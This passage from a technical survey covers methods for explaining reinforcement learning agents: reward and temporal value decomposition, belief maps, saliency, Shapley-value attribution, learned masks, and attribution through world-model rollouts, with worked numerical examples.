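A second version, Q-Mask, fixes this problem by giving each component's Q-network only the masked state, so nothing outside the masks can affect the choice. But Q-Mask must be given the partial rewards in advance, and its agent scored lower in both games.

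On the Atari games, Lu and colleagues judged by eye that R-Mask's masks were clearer than Q-Mask's. Q-Mask did better in a small grid with a monster and a treasure, where they knew the correct masks. The treasure reward depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure, so the correct treasure mask keeps only those two. Over ten runs, Q-Mask came close to that mask, while R-Mask kept the monster's position in it.

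R-Mask's total predictions were still good. For a step onto the treasure, which earns 2, it predicted 2.288 for the treasure part and −0.29 for the monster part. The total, 1.998, is almost exactly right because the two errors cancel.

The method also doesn't help when the only reward is a single bonus at the door, because it assumes that the reward comes from several sources, even if the agent sees only their sum. Lu and colleagues leave the case of a single reward to future work.

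### When the rewards arrive

Even a single bonus arrives at a particular time, so any value can be split by time. Let r₀ be the reward for the action itself and r_h the reward h steps later. Then

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

where E stands for the expected value under the agent's policy. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, the episode ends after three steps, and gamma is 0.9:

| | Now | One step later | Two steps later | Q-value |
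|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reward | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | |
| Left, discounted | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Right, reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Right, discounted | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The two Q-values are equal, so they don't show that left brings its reward at once while right brings a larger reward later. The split also shows how much the tie depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, right would be worth about 9.03 and left 8.3.

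*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) builds this split into the agent. For each action, the network outputs the next N expected rewards, already discounted, and one last number for the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The agent adds these up and takes the action with the highest total, so the explanation consists of the same numbers the agent uses to choose.

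Each entry in the list has its own training target. The target for the first entry is the reward just received. The target for each later entry except the last is gamma times the entry one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after this action. The target for the last entry is gamma times the sum of the next state's last two entries. Towers and colleagues found that training only on the sum, as in ordinary Q-learning, did not produce the right entries, since many different lists have the same sum.

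These agents are new networks that learned to imitate already trained Atari agents from the original agents' stored experience. In Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the new agents came close to the originals' scores and Q-values, and ran about 10 percent slower in training. An explanation obtained this way describes the new agent, and applies to the original only as far as the two match.

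With N set to 40, a Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The predicted timing was precise for the first two rewards, 6 and 15 steps ahead, but later predictions were spread over several steps. Agents in these games receive rewards as 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of a reward. The evaluation measured game scores and total Q-values, but not the accuracy of the individual entries.

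In another game, Seaquest, they compared firing with doing nothing. The difference between the two lists had one positive and one negative spike, and then the lists agreed. The agent apparently expected to score either way, but slightly later if it did nothing. An RDX adds up rewards over time, so the two spikes would largely cancel and the delay would be hard to see.

Splitting the value by time also lets researchers attribute one future reward at a time. In one Breakout frame, a saliency map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This fits how the game works, but Towers and colleagues did not test the maps by moving the ball or removing bricks.

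For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps. With five steps per entry, for example, six entries cover 30 rewards, but an entry doesn't show at which of its five steps a reward is expected.

### The probability and timing of events

An expected reward can still be ambiguous. An expected penalty of 50 in six steps could be a certain loss of 50 or a 50% chance of losing 100. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* deals with this by predicting events, such as refuelling or a breakdown. The expected outcome O_h(s, a) of an event is the probability that it happens h steps after the agent takes action a in state s.

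Recorded runs of the policy contain few of the actions it rejects, so the method learns from more varied experience by way of fixed-horizon values. Let Q_h(s, a) count only the first h steps. Its training target is the outcome just observed plus gamma times Q_{h−1} for the next state and the action the policy would take there. Subtracting neighbouring values then gives the outcome at a single step:

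O_h(s, a) = (Q_{h+1}(s, a) − Q_h(s, a)) / γ^h

The same formula works for rewards. For "left" in the example above, Q₁ is 4.5 and Q₂ is 8.1, so the expected reward one step later is (8.1 − 4.5) / 0.9 = 4. When the values are stored in a table, the fixed-horizon values converge to the correct ones under much the same conditions as in drQ.

The prediction stops at a chosen horizon H. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the part beyond the horizon can be as large as γ^H / (1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9 and a horizon of 30 steps, this is about 4 percent of the largest possible value. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 and the same horizon, it would be 91 percent.

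One test of the method used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. Traffic blocks one move in ten, and running out of fuel carries a penalty of 100. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely deliver the passenger after 9 or 10 steps without refuelling. With 9 units, it would refuel first and deliver the passenger somewhere between steps 23 and 29. The event probabilities therefore showed a fuel threshold in the policy that an observer would otherwise have to find by trying many starting states.

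In another state, the agent moved south despite a roughly 50 percent chance of running out of fuel six steps later. The detour to the east carried a similar risk slightly earlier. South was better because it brought the passenger's rewards sooner and avoided the penalty of a longer trip. Someone who saw only the prediction for south might have concluded that the agent ignored the danger.

Because the task is small, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities. The squared errors of the predictions, averaged over the states from 10,000 episodes, were below 0.001 for every event. The largest single errors were much higher, especially for rejected actions. They reached 0.44 for the probability of a delivery and 0.78 for the probability of a move, compared with 0.12 and 0.28 for chosen actions. The paper calls the explanations reliable, which is true in the typical case, but comparing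 a chosen action with a rejected one relies on the less accurate predictions for the rejected action.

These predictors are also separate from the Q-values that the agent acts on. If the agent overestimated the risk of running out of fuel, a well-trained predictor would show the real risk under its policy, not the overestimate that caused the behaviour. Towers and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent acts on the sum of the predicted rewards.

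### Why Q-values do not reveal the expected future

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argued that it is impossible in general to read the expected future from a trained agent's Q-values. In their example, an agent starts at a fork. Each branch leads to a state where one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and there is no discounting. Both branches are worth 2, so the value at the fork is 2 whichever branch the agent expects to take.

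This example depends on a tie, because without one a person who had the whole Q-table and knew the rules of the environment could follow the best action from state to state. In a small variant, the Q-table alone is not enough even without a tie. An agent can press "go" at the start, which takes it to state A or state B. In either state its only action is "collect", which earns 2 and ends the episode. Some episodes begin in A or B, so the agent learns values for both.

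1. In the first environment, "go" leads to A. In the second, it leads to B.
2. In both environments, "go" is worth 2, "collect" in A is worth 2 and "collect" in B is worth 2. The Q-tables are identical.
3. A method that uses only the Q-table must therefore predict the same future for both.
4. The futures differ, so the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

This kind of explanation can be produced after training if the aim is to predict what the agent will do next, although Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can produce it. A simulator, a world model or new experience can supply the missing information about where "go" leads. The taxi predictors were trained this way, for an already finished policy. But these sources don't show which futures went into the agent's estimate during training, and those may differ from what happens later. For example, an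 agent that learned from a few unlucky games may expect bad luck that a simulator won't reproduce.

### A map of expected visits

Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected future while the agent learns. For each action in each state, they keep a belief map, H(s, a). It has one entry for every state-action pair in the environment, which estimates how often the agent will pass through that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

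H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward. In the two-state example, the map for "go" ends up with a 1 at "collect in A" in the first environment and at "collect in B" in the second, so it distinguishes the two futures, which the Q-table could not.

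The map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each entry by that pair's reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. The proof is by induction. At the start everything is zero, so the equality holds. Each update then mixes the old number with a target in the same proportions for the map and for the Q-value, so if the equality held before the update, it still holds afterwards. The guarantee has three conditions:

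- The Q-values and the maps are tables that start at zero.
- The agent updates both together, from the same experience and with the same learning rate.
- The reward is fixed by the current state and action.

If the maps start with random numbers, the equality can fail at first, although the maps still converge to the true expected visits. Neural networks start with random weights, so the equality is not guaranteed for them. Blackjack did not meet the third condition because the reward depends on the dealer's cards. Yau and colleagues fixed this by adding four end states (bust, won, drew and lost), each with its own reward.

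The equality holds after every update, even while the Q-values are still wrong, so the map is useful for explaining mistakes. One blackjack agent had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated how often another card would make it go bust. Simulating the game forward would not have revealed this, because the simulated cards follow the true odds.

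The researchers also compared the maps for a taxi agent's best and second-best actions. In one state, the maps showed two different but equally good routes, a real case of the ambiguity from their proof.

A belief map doesn't show the order of visits, so early in a taxi journey, the way to the passenger and the way back overlap on the map. A frequently visited state isn't necessarily a reason for the action either, since the taxi may have to cross the same junction on every route. Subtracting one action's map from another's and weighting the result by reward would remove such entries.

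The full set of maps also grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. A pole-balancing task with 162 states and 2 actions has 324 state-action pairs, so its maps have 324² entries, or about 105,000. Yau and colleagues say the method suits small problems best. For larger ones, they suggest mapping human concepts instead of states. A chess program's move could then be explained by the pinned knight it is expected to lead to.

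### What these methods add to a rendered rollout

A world-model agent already produces frames and predicted rewards for the steps that a rollout covers. For those steps, predicted reward lists, event probabilities and belief maps are mainly useful as a substitute for rollouts in agents without a world model.

The three methods have some advantages over a rollout. The taxi researchers point out that a learned model's errors build up from step to step, and that a few sampled rollouts cover only some of the possible futures. A single rendered taxi ride would either run into traffic or not, while the event probabilities account for both. A time split can also reach further into the future. DreamerV3's critic gives a single number for everything after the 16 imagined steps, and a list like the one Towers and colleagues used could divide that number into separate rewards. Of the three, only a belief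 map shows which states a Q-value was built from, but it needs a table of states, and nobody could keep one for all possible camera images.

Named components and learned factors show how a reward divides into parts, which even a perfect rollout's frames don't show. Rewritten reward code could score imagined steps if someone could recover its inputs, such as the water levels, from the latent state. R-Mask needs only an image and an action, so it could in principle run on rendered frames, but Lu and colleagues trained and tested it only on real game screens.

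## Attributing a value to features of the state

An attribution method gives each feature of a state, such as a pixel, an object or a coordinate, a score for its contribution to a number that the agent computed. This number, F(s), can be the value of the state s, the Q-value of an action, the probability of an action under the policy, or the difference between two Q-values. A feature can score high for one of these numbers and zero for another. The method doesn't require a reward divided into named parts, so it also works for a robot whose only reward is a bonus at the door.

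### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast F changes when feature i changes slightly:

score_i = ∂F(s)/∂s_i

Gradient methods score every pixel with one backward pass through the network. The scores explain whichever quantity is differentiated, such as the value or the policy's probability of an action. To explain a preference between two actions, one can differentiate Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂).

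A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a critic computes value by multiplying the visible fraction of a door by 20, with a maximum of 10. When the whole door is in view, hiding a sliver of it doesn't change the value, so the gradient is zero. Yet the value would drop from 10 to 0 if the door disappeared.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solve this problem. The method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual state:

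score_i = (s_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(s − b))/∂s_i dt

In the example, the gradient is 20 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the door's score is 10. The scores always add up to F(s) − F(b), but they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black vase scores zero even if the critic relies on it heavily, because s_i − b_i is zero for its pixels. The path also runs through faded images that the agent never saw in training.

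### Blurring part of the image

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues applied a different approach, perturbation saliency, to Atari agents in 2018. It blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network on the blurred frame s′, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this at regular intervals across the frame produces a saliency map. The scores for the value and for the policy are

value score = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

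policy score = ½ Σ_a (π(s, a) − π(s′, a))²

where π(s, a) is the policy's output for action a. An agent with an actor and a critic therefore gets two maps, one for each network. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that raised the value by 3 and a patch that lowered it by 3 both score 4.5. Blurring one patch at a time also misses features that can stand in for each other. If either a door or an exit sign is enough for a value of 10, blurring one of them changes nothing, and both score zero.

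The policy score has another weakness, because it also counts changes among the actions that the agent rejected. Puri, Verma and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). For an agent with Q-values, SARFA first converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

It then combines two quantities for the chosen action â:

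Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp is the drop in the chosen action's probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the relative probabilities of the other actions after and before the blurring. The score is high only if the chosen action's probability drops and the other actions' relative probabilities stay roughly the same.

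Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and takes the first:

| Blurred patch | Chosen action | Second action | Third action | Policy score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 |

Patch C only swaps the two rejected actions. Its policy score is more than half of patch A's, but its SARFA score is zero. Patch B lowers the chosen action's probability as much as patch A does, but its SARFA score is lower than patch A's because patch B also changes the order of the other two actions.

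SARFA compares the chosen action with all the others together, rather than with one named alternative. Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change its attributions, but multiplying every Q-value by 10 does, because that changes the softmax probabilities. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would still behave the same after the multiplication.

### Shapley values

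Shapley values account for features that can substitute for each other by considering every combination of known and unknown features. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives the example of a parliament whose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can pass it together, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

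For an agent, the players are the n features of a state. Let v(C) be the number to be explained when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that does not contain i. This is the average change when feature i becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. With two features it is simply

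φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

If the value is 0 when neither the door nor the exit sign is known and 10 when at least one is, each gets a score of 5.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none.
- If the number is a weighted sum of two others, each score is the same weighted sum of the two scores.
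- Two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

Because of the second condition, subtracting one Q-value's scores from another's explains the difference between the two actions. But the conditions don't specify what an agent does, or what its critic predicts, when a feature is unknown, so the scores depend on how v is defined for that case.

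### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) is the framework that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* sets out. It defines v(C) separately for the three things it explains:

- For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in C. SVERL averages the action's probability over all the states the agent visits that have the same values for those features.
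- For the outcome, v(C) is the expected return if the agent acts on this partial knowledge whenever it is in the state in question and acts normally everywhere else.
- For the prediction, v(C) is the average value estimate over the visited states that have the same values for those features.

In the paper's example, a car passes two junctions. The sign at the first has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each action costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the values are 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The arrow and the distance get the same score as each other in every case:

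| What SVERL explains | Score of each feature, first junction | Score of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return, because both turns are equally good. The prediction scores there are negative only because the value, 8, is below the car's average of 8.5.

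The earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives two examples in which attributing the value function goes wrong in opposite ways. In the first, an agent moves on a four-cell grid where going north is always best. The value is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row. In a bottom cell, the row coordinate scores −0.5 because knowing it lowers the predicted value from 8.5 to 8. But an agent that didn't know its row would still go north and earn the same return, so the coordinate contributes nothing to performance.

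In the second example, a game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, the agent must block the opponent's line or lose. With optimal play every game ends in a draw, so every position has a value of 0 and all nine squares get a score of 0. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, which determine where the agent must block.

The same feature can also have a positive score of one type and a negative score of another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code consists of two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it narrows down the next guess. Its prediction score is strongly negative because the clue leaves two possible codes, so the agent expects a lower return than it would after a clue of zero, which would have left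 only BB.

For an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, attributing the difference between two Q-values is more useful than attributing the state's value. On the grid, if bumping into a wall wastes a step, going north is worth 1 more than going east in every cell, so both coordinates correctly get an attribution of zero. In the tic-tac-toe position, blocking is worth 0 and every other move is worth −1, but the state's value doesn't show this difference.

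Averaging behaviour or prediction scores over the states the agent visits can't show which features matter most overall, even when the scores are correct. The average is exactly zero for every feature, because the scores measure deviations from an average over those same states. The car's prediction scores of −0.25 and +0.25, for example, average to zero.

The outcome scores also don't show how a feature affects the outcome. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores, possibly because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The researchers needed a separate behaviour attribution to test this explanation, and the result supported it.

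### Features that always occur together

Suppose a value function depends only on whether there is a door. It returns 10 if there is one and 0 if not. In training, a gem is always beside the door, and the two appear in one state out of five, so the average value is 2. In a state with both, how much of the 10 should be attributed to the door and how much to the gem?

One answer respects the correlation, as SVERL does. If only the gem is known, there must also be a door, so the expected value is 10. It is also 10 if only the door is known. The two scores are

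door: ½ (10 − 2) + ½ (10 − 10) = 4

gem: ½ (10 − 2) + ½ (10 − 10) = 4

The other answer breaks the correlation by filling in unknown features at random, independently of the known ones. If only the gem is known, there is a door one time in five, so the expected value is 2. The scores become

door: ½ (10 − 2) + ½ (10 − 2) = 8

gem: ½ (2 − 2) + ½ (10 − 10) = 0

The second answer correctly identifies which features the function uses. But calculating it requires the function's value for a room with a gem and no door, which never occurred in training. That value is reliable here because the function is known. A neural network would not have been trained on such rooms, so its output for them may reveal little about how it evaluates the rooms it was trained on.

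Respecting the correlation avoids these unfamiliar states but hides differences between agents. All five functions below give 10 when both objects are present and 0 when neither is, so they agree in every training state:

| What gives a value of 10 | Value of door alone | Value of gem alone | Scores respecting the correlation (door, gem) | Scores breaking it (door, gem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door | 10 | 0 | 4, 4 | 8, 0 |
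| The gem | 0 | 10 | 4, 4 | 0, 8 |
| 5 from each | 5 | 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Either one | 10 | 10 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only both together | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Scores that preserve the correlation between doors and gems can't distinguish a robot that values doors from one that values gems. Scores that break the correlation can, but only because they use states that never occurred, and they still can't separate the last three functions. Separating those requires looking directly at the values of the door alone and the gem alone.

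The car example has the same problem. The car follows only the arrow, yet SVERL gives the distance half the credit for its turn, because the distance identifies the junction just as well. If one instead assumes the car turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets zero.

The 2025 SVERL paper favors preserving the correlation. It argues that a policy's output in an impossible state has no clear meaning, and that neural networks tend to use every feature a little anyway. This choice is reasonable for finding which information goes with a high value, but poor for predicting what the agent would pursue if the door and the gem were in different rooms.

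### The cost of exact Shapley values

Exact SVERL scores require a calculation for every subset of the features, and each calculation averages over the states. The computation for one explanation therefore grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. The Minesweeper game had 16 squares, which give 65,536 subsets, and about 175,000 states. The paper describes this as the limit of what is feasible. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 features, which is far too many for exact scores.

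Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with trained networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in three steps:

1. A first network sees a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the policy's output for the full state. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is v(C).
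2. A second network predicts a score for every feature. Training pushes the scores in a randomly chosen set C to add up to v(C) − v(∅).
3. The method divides any remaining error equally among the features, so that the scores add up to the correct total.

Outcomes need one more network, which estimates the return of an agent that has only partial knowledge in the state being explained.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the outcome scores and for both quantities they depend on. That is a root-mean-square error below 0.1, which could still matter for scores as small as the car's 0.25. Errors also accumulated, since a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

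In larger versions of the game, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training was stable and needed about the same number of updates even as the number of states grew. But nobody can calculate the exact scores for games of that size, and a low training error only means that the second network's outputs are close to the first's. In one of these games, recent guesses that together narrowed down the code scored highest, and empty rows scored about zero. This pattern looks sensible but doesn't test the accuracy of the scores.

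The researchers also tried replacing the first network with the policy's output in one randomly chosen matching state each time. In the small game, this halved total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C). Finding matching states is harder for agents that see images, because their stored experience covers only a small part of the possible states.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

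Another way to find important features is to train a network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing what the agent does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that keeping the action the same is the wrong aim. Whether a car avoids a collision by steering left by 0.12 or 0.15, its behaviour and reward are essentially the same, but an explanation that must reproduce exactly 0.12 may highlight details that don't affect the reward. In their second example, one agent moves right to catch a ball and another moves right to avoid a different ball, so matching their actions would give the same explanation for both.

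Their method, RL-in-RL, matches rewards instead. A network produces a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the agent's fixed policy π picks an action from the masked image. The environment then carries out this action from the real state. The mask network receives the reward

r̃ = −[R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(s·m))]²

and a penalty for large masks. It has to learn by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the environment's reward function. Another version compares the rewards over several steps, with the mask applied only to the first.

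The researchers had the agents play three Atari games using only the masked images. Average returns with RL-in-RL were close to those with a mask network trained to match actions: 2,802 versus 2,755 in Enduro, 2,561 versus 2,357 in Seaquest, and 738 versus 740 in Space Invaders. Perturbation and gradient maps did much worse, averaging 1,741 and 820 in Enduro. This supports learned masks but gives little reason to prefer training them on rewards over training them to match actions.

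The clearest difference appeared in Duckietown, a driving simulator. The action-matching masks highlighted the left white, middle yellow and right white lines, while RL-in-RL mostly highlighted only the right one. When the researchers removed the lines one at a time, the agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, dropped slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one. When they used reinforcement learning to match actions, the masks highlighted the yellow line again. This suggests that the difference came from the choice of target rather than the training method.

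The removal test shows that the car's success didn't depend on the yellow line, but the line may still have affected the steering. Yang and colleagues also trained a new agent without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They took this as proof that the highlight was irrelevant, but a network that has never seen a yellow line may still react to one.

In SVERL's terms, matching actions explains behaviour and matching rewards explains the outcome. The sign at the car's first junction determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return, so reward matching could leave the sign out of the explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore have a good case when the aim is to explain what the agent's success depends on, but not when it is to explain why the agent took this action.

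Reward matching also works poorly for an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If a robot follows a blue carpet away from the door and earns nothing, it may also earn nothing with the whole image hidden. The rewards then match, and the penalty for large masks favours an empty one, so the explanation would omit the carpet even though the robot was following it. The same can happen at any step where every action earns the same reward, although comparing rewards over more steps makes this less likely.

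### Masks that contrast actions

More recent work has returned to matching actions. In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced VisionMask, which learns a separate mask for each possible action. For action a, it keeps the pixels selected by the mask m_a and replaces the rest with a background r:

s_a = s·m_a + r·(1 − m_a)

The agent itself stays fixed. Training gives the mask network three aims:

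- With the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action, and the other actions' masks should support it less.
- With only the pixels outside a mask, the agent should have no preference among its actions.
- Each mask should cover only a small part of the image.

VisionMask explains the policy's output, and like SARFA it contrasts the chosen action with the alternatives. Unlike perturbation saliency, it tests many pixels together.

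Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. One measure was how often the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one. The table shows three of the environments. Explainer is a method from 2022 that learns masks for image classifiers.

| Method | Super Mario Bros | Seaquest | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | 16.9% | 44.6% | 92.7% |
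| SARFA | 16.9% | 44.8% | 97.6% |
| Explainer | 92.2% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 99.6% | 98.1% |

VisionMask had the highest score in all six environments. But its training rewards almost exactly what this test measures, while perturbation and SARFA maps only rank regions and were not designed as masks. Explainer is a fairer comparison, and VisionMask leads it by about 1 to 9 percentage points.

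Two other measures add or remove pixels in order of importance and track the probability of the chosen action. VisionMask did best on these too, except on the removal test in Super Mario Bros, where RISE was slightly better. The results depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, using black instead of the background lowered VisionMask's score for adding pixels from 67.5 to 51.7, but improved its score for removing them, where lower is better, from 20.4 to 16.8. As with the door and the gem, the agent has to respond to images it never saw in training, and there is no neutral way to make them.

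The researchers also edited a few scenes. In one, Mario moved left and the mask highlighted a piranha plant. When they removed the plant, Mario jumped right instead. This is direct evidence that the plant affected the agent's choice, but a few selected scenes can't show how often the masks are right.

In a user study, 63 people viewed VisionMask's maps for nine decisions, and over 89 percent found the maps helpful for understanding the agent. The study didn't compare them with other maps or test whether people could predict what the agent would do next.

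## Decomposition and attribution on an imagined rollout

VisionMask explains a decision by masking the frame that the agent just observed. When an agent plans with a world model, its decision also depends on states it has only predicted. Decomposition and attribution can both be extended to these states, but decomposition needs outputs that a standard world model lacks, and attribution has to run back through the model's predictions.

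### Scoring a plan

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two plans of three actions each. A planner scores each plan as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, z₀.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state from z₀ and the plan's first action, then repeats this for the other two actions. The results are ẑ₁, ẑ₂ and ẑ₃.
3. The reward head predicts a reward from each of these states.
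4. The planner discounts the rewards and adds them up.
5. The critic estimates the value of the last state, and the planner discounts this value and adds it too.

For a plan of H steps, the score is

S = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H V(ẑ_H)

where r̂ₖ is the predicted reward at step k and V is the critic's estimate. Let gamma be 0.9. In plan A, the robot scrapes a shelf at the first step, which costs 2, and delivers a parcel at the third, which earns 10. The critic values the state after that at 5. Plan B brings no rewards in its three steps, but the critic values its last state at 12.

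| | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, step 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Delivery, step 3 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Final value | 0.729 × 5 = 3.645 | 0.729 × 12 = 8.748 | −5.103 |
| Score | 9.745 | 8.748 | +0.997 |

The planner chooses plan A by a margin of 0.997. Plan B's whole score comes from its final value, a single number. Its rendered frames would show a robot that doesn't hit or deliver anything, so they wouldn't explain why the plan scores almost as well as plan A. The choice also depends heavily on this number, since the planner would have chosen plan B if the critic had valued its last state at 13.4 instead of 12.

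### Splitting the rewards and the final value

The table can label rewards "collision" and "delivery" only if the world model has a separate reward head for each component. A single reward head would output only −2 and +10, and a viewer would have to guess the reasons from the frames. Splitting the final value also requires one critic per component. As in drQ, all these critics have to estimate the returns of the same policy, or their values won't sum to the total value.

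Splitting the rewards alone can give the wrong explanation. Here are two ways in which the final values of 5 and 12 could divide:

| | Plan A's final value | Plan B's final value | Difference in delivery | Difference in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | delivery 7, collision −2 | delivery 13, collision −1 | +3.726 | −2.729 |
| Case 2 | delivery 5, collision 0 | delivery 20, collision −8 | −2.835 | +3.832 |

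The differences include the rewards from the first three steps, and in both cases they add up to 0.997. In case 1, the robot chooses plan A because it expects more from deliveries, despite more collisions. In case 2, it expects less from deliveries and chooses plan A to avoid collisions. Someone who saw only the predicted rewards, +8.1 for delivery and −2 for collision, would wrongly conclude that the robot chose plan A in case 2 for the deliveries, despite the collisions.

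The components also have to be in the same units as the reward before they are added. DreamerV3 uses prediction targets based on symlog, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes. Symlog compresses large numbers by replacing x with ln(1 + x), and −x with −ln(1 + x). A reward of 10 for a delivery becomes 2.40, and a reward of −2 for a collision becomes −1.10. Adding the compressed numbers and converting the sum back gives 2.67, whereas converting each number back before adding gives the correct total of 8.

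Having several critics isn't enough for a decomposition either. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes agents with two actor-critic pairs, one for the task reward and one for an intrinsic reward that drives exploration. Each critic evaluates a different actor, so their values can't be added up.

*CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the latent state instead of the reward. It groups features into four sets by whether the agent can control them and whether they matter for reward, then predicts the reward from the two reward-relevant sets. This narrows the search for the features behind a reward, but features related to delivery and collision could still be in the same set.

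There seems to be no published test of component explanations on imagined rollouts. Safe reinforcement learning would be a natural place to start, because researchers there often keep a safety cost separate from the task reward.

### Tracing the score back

Attribution doesn't need separate reward heads, but someone has to decide how far back to trace the score. The nearest stopping point is the last predicted state. With the plan's actions held fixed, the gradient there is

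∂S/∂ẑ₃ = γ² ∂r̂₃/∂ẑ₃ + γ³ ∂V/∂ẑ₃

An earlier state affects the score through its own reward and through every later state:

∂S/∂ẑ₂ = γ ∂r̂₂/∂ẑ₂ + (∂ẑ₃/∂ẑ₂)ᵀ ∂S/∂ẑ₃

Repeating this step leads back to z₀, and one more step back through the encoder reaches the observation's pixels. The first Dreamer agent, described in *Dream to Control* (2019), used much the same path for training. Its actor learns how to change its actions from gradients of the imagined return, which run back through the predicted values, rewards and states to those actions.

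The features that get credit for a reward depend on which state in the rollout the reward is traced back to. In plan A's last state, the delivery reward may depend on the parcel being at the customer's desk. In the current state, it may depend on an open door, because the world model predicts no delivery if the door is shut. Removing either feature would reduce the plan's delivery reward by 8.1, so each could get a score of 8.1. Adding the two scores would count the same reward twice, because they trace it to two different times.

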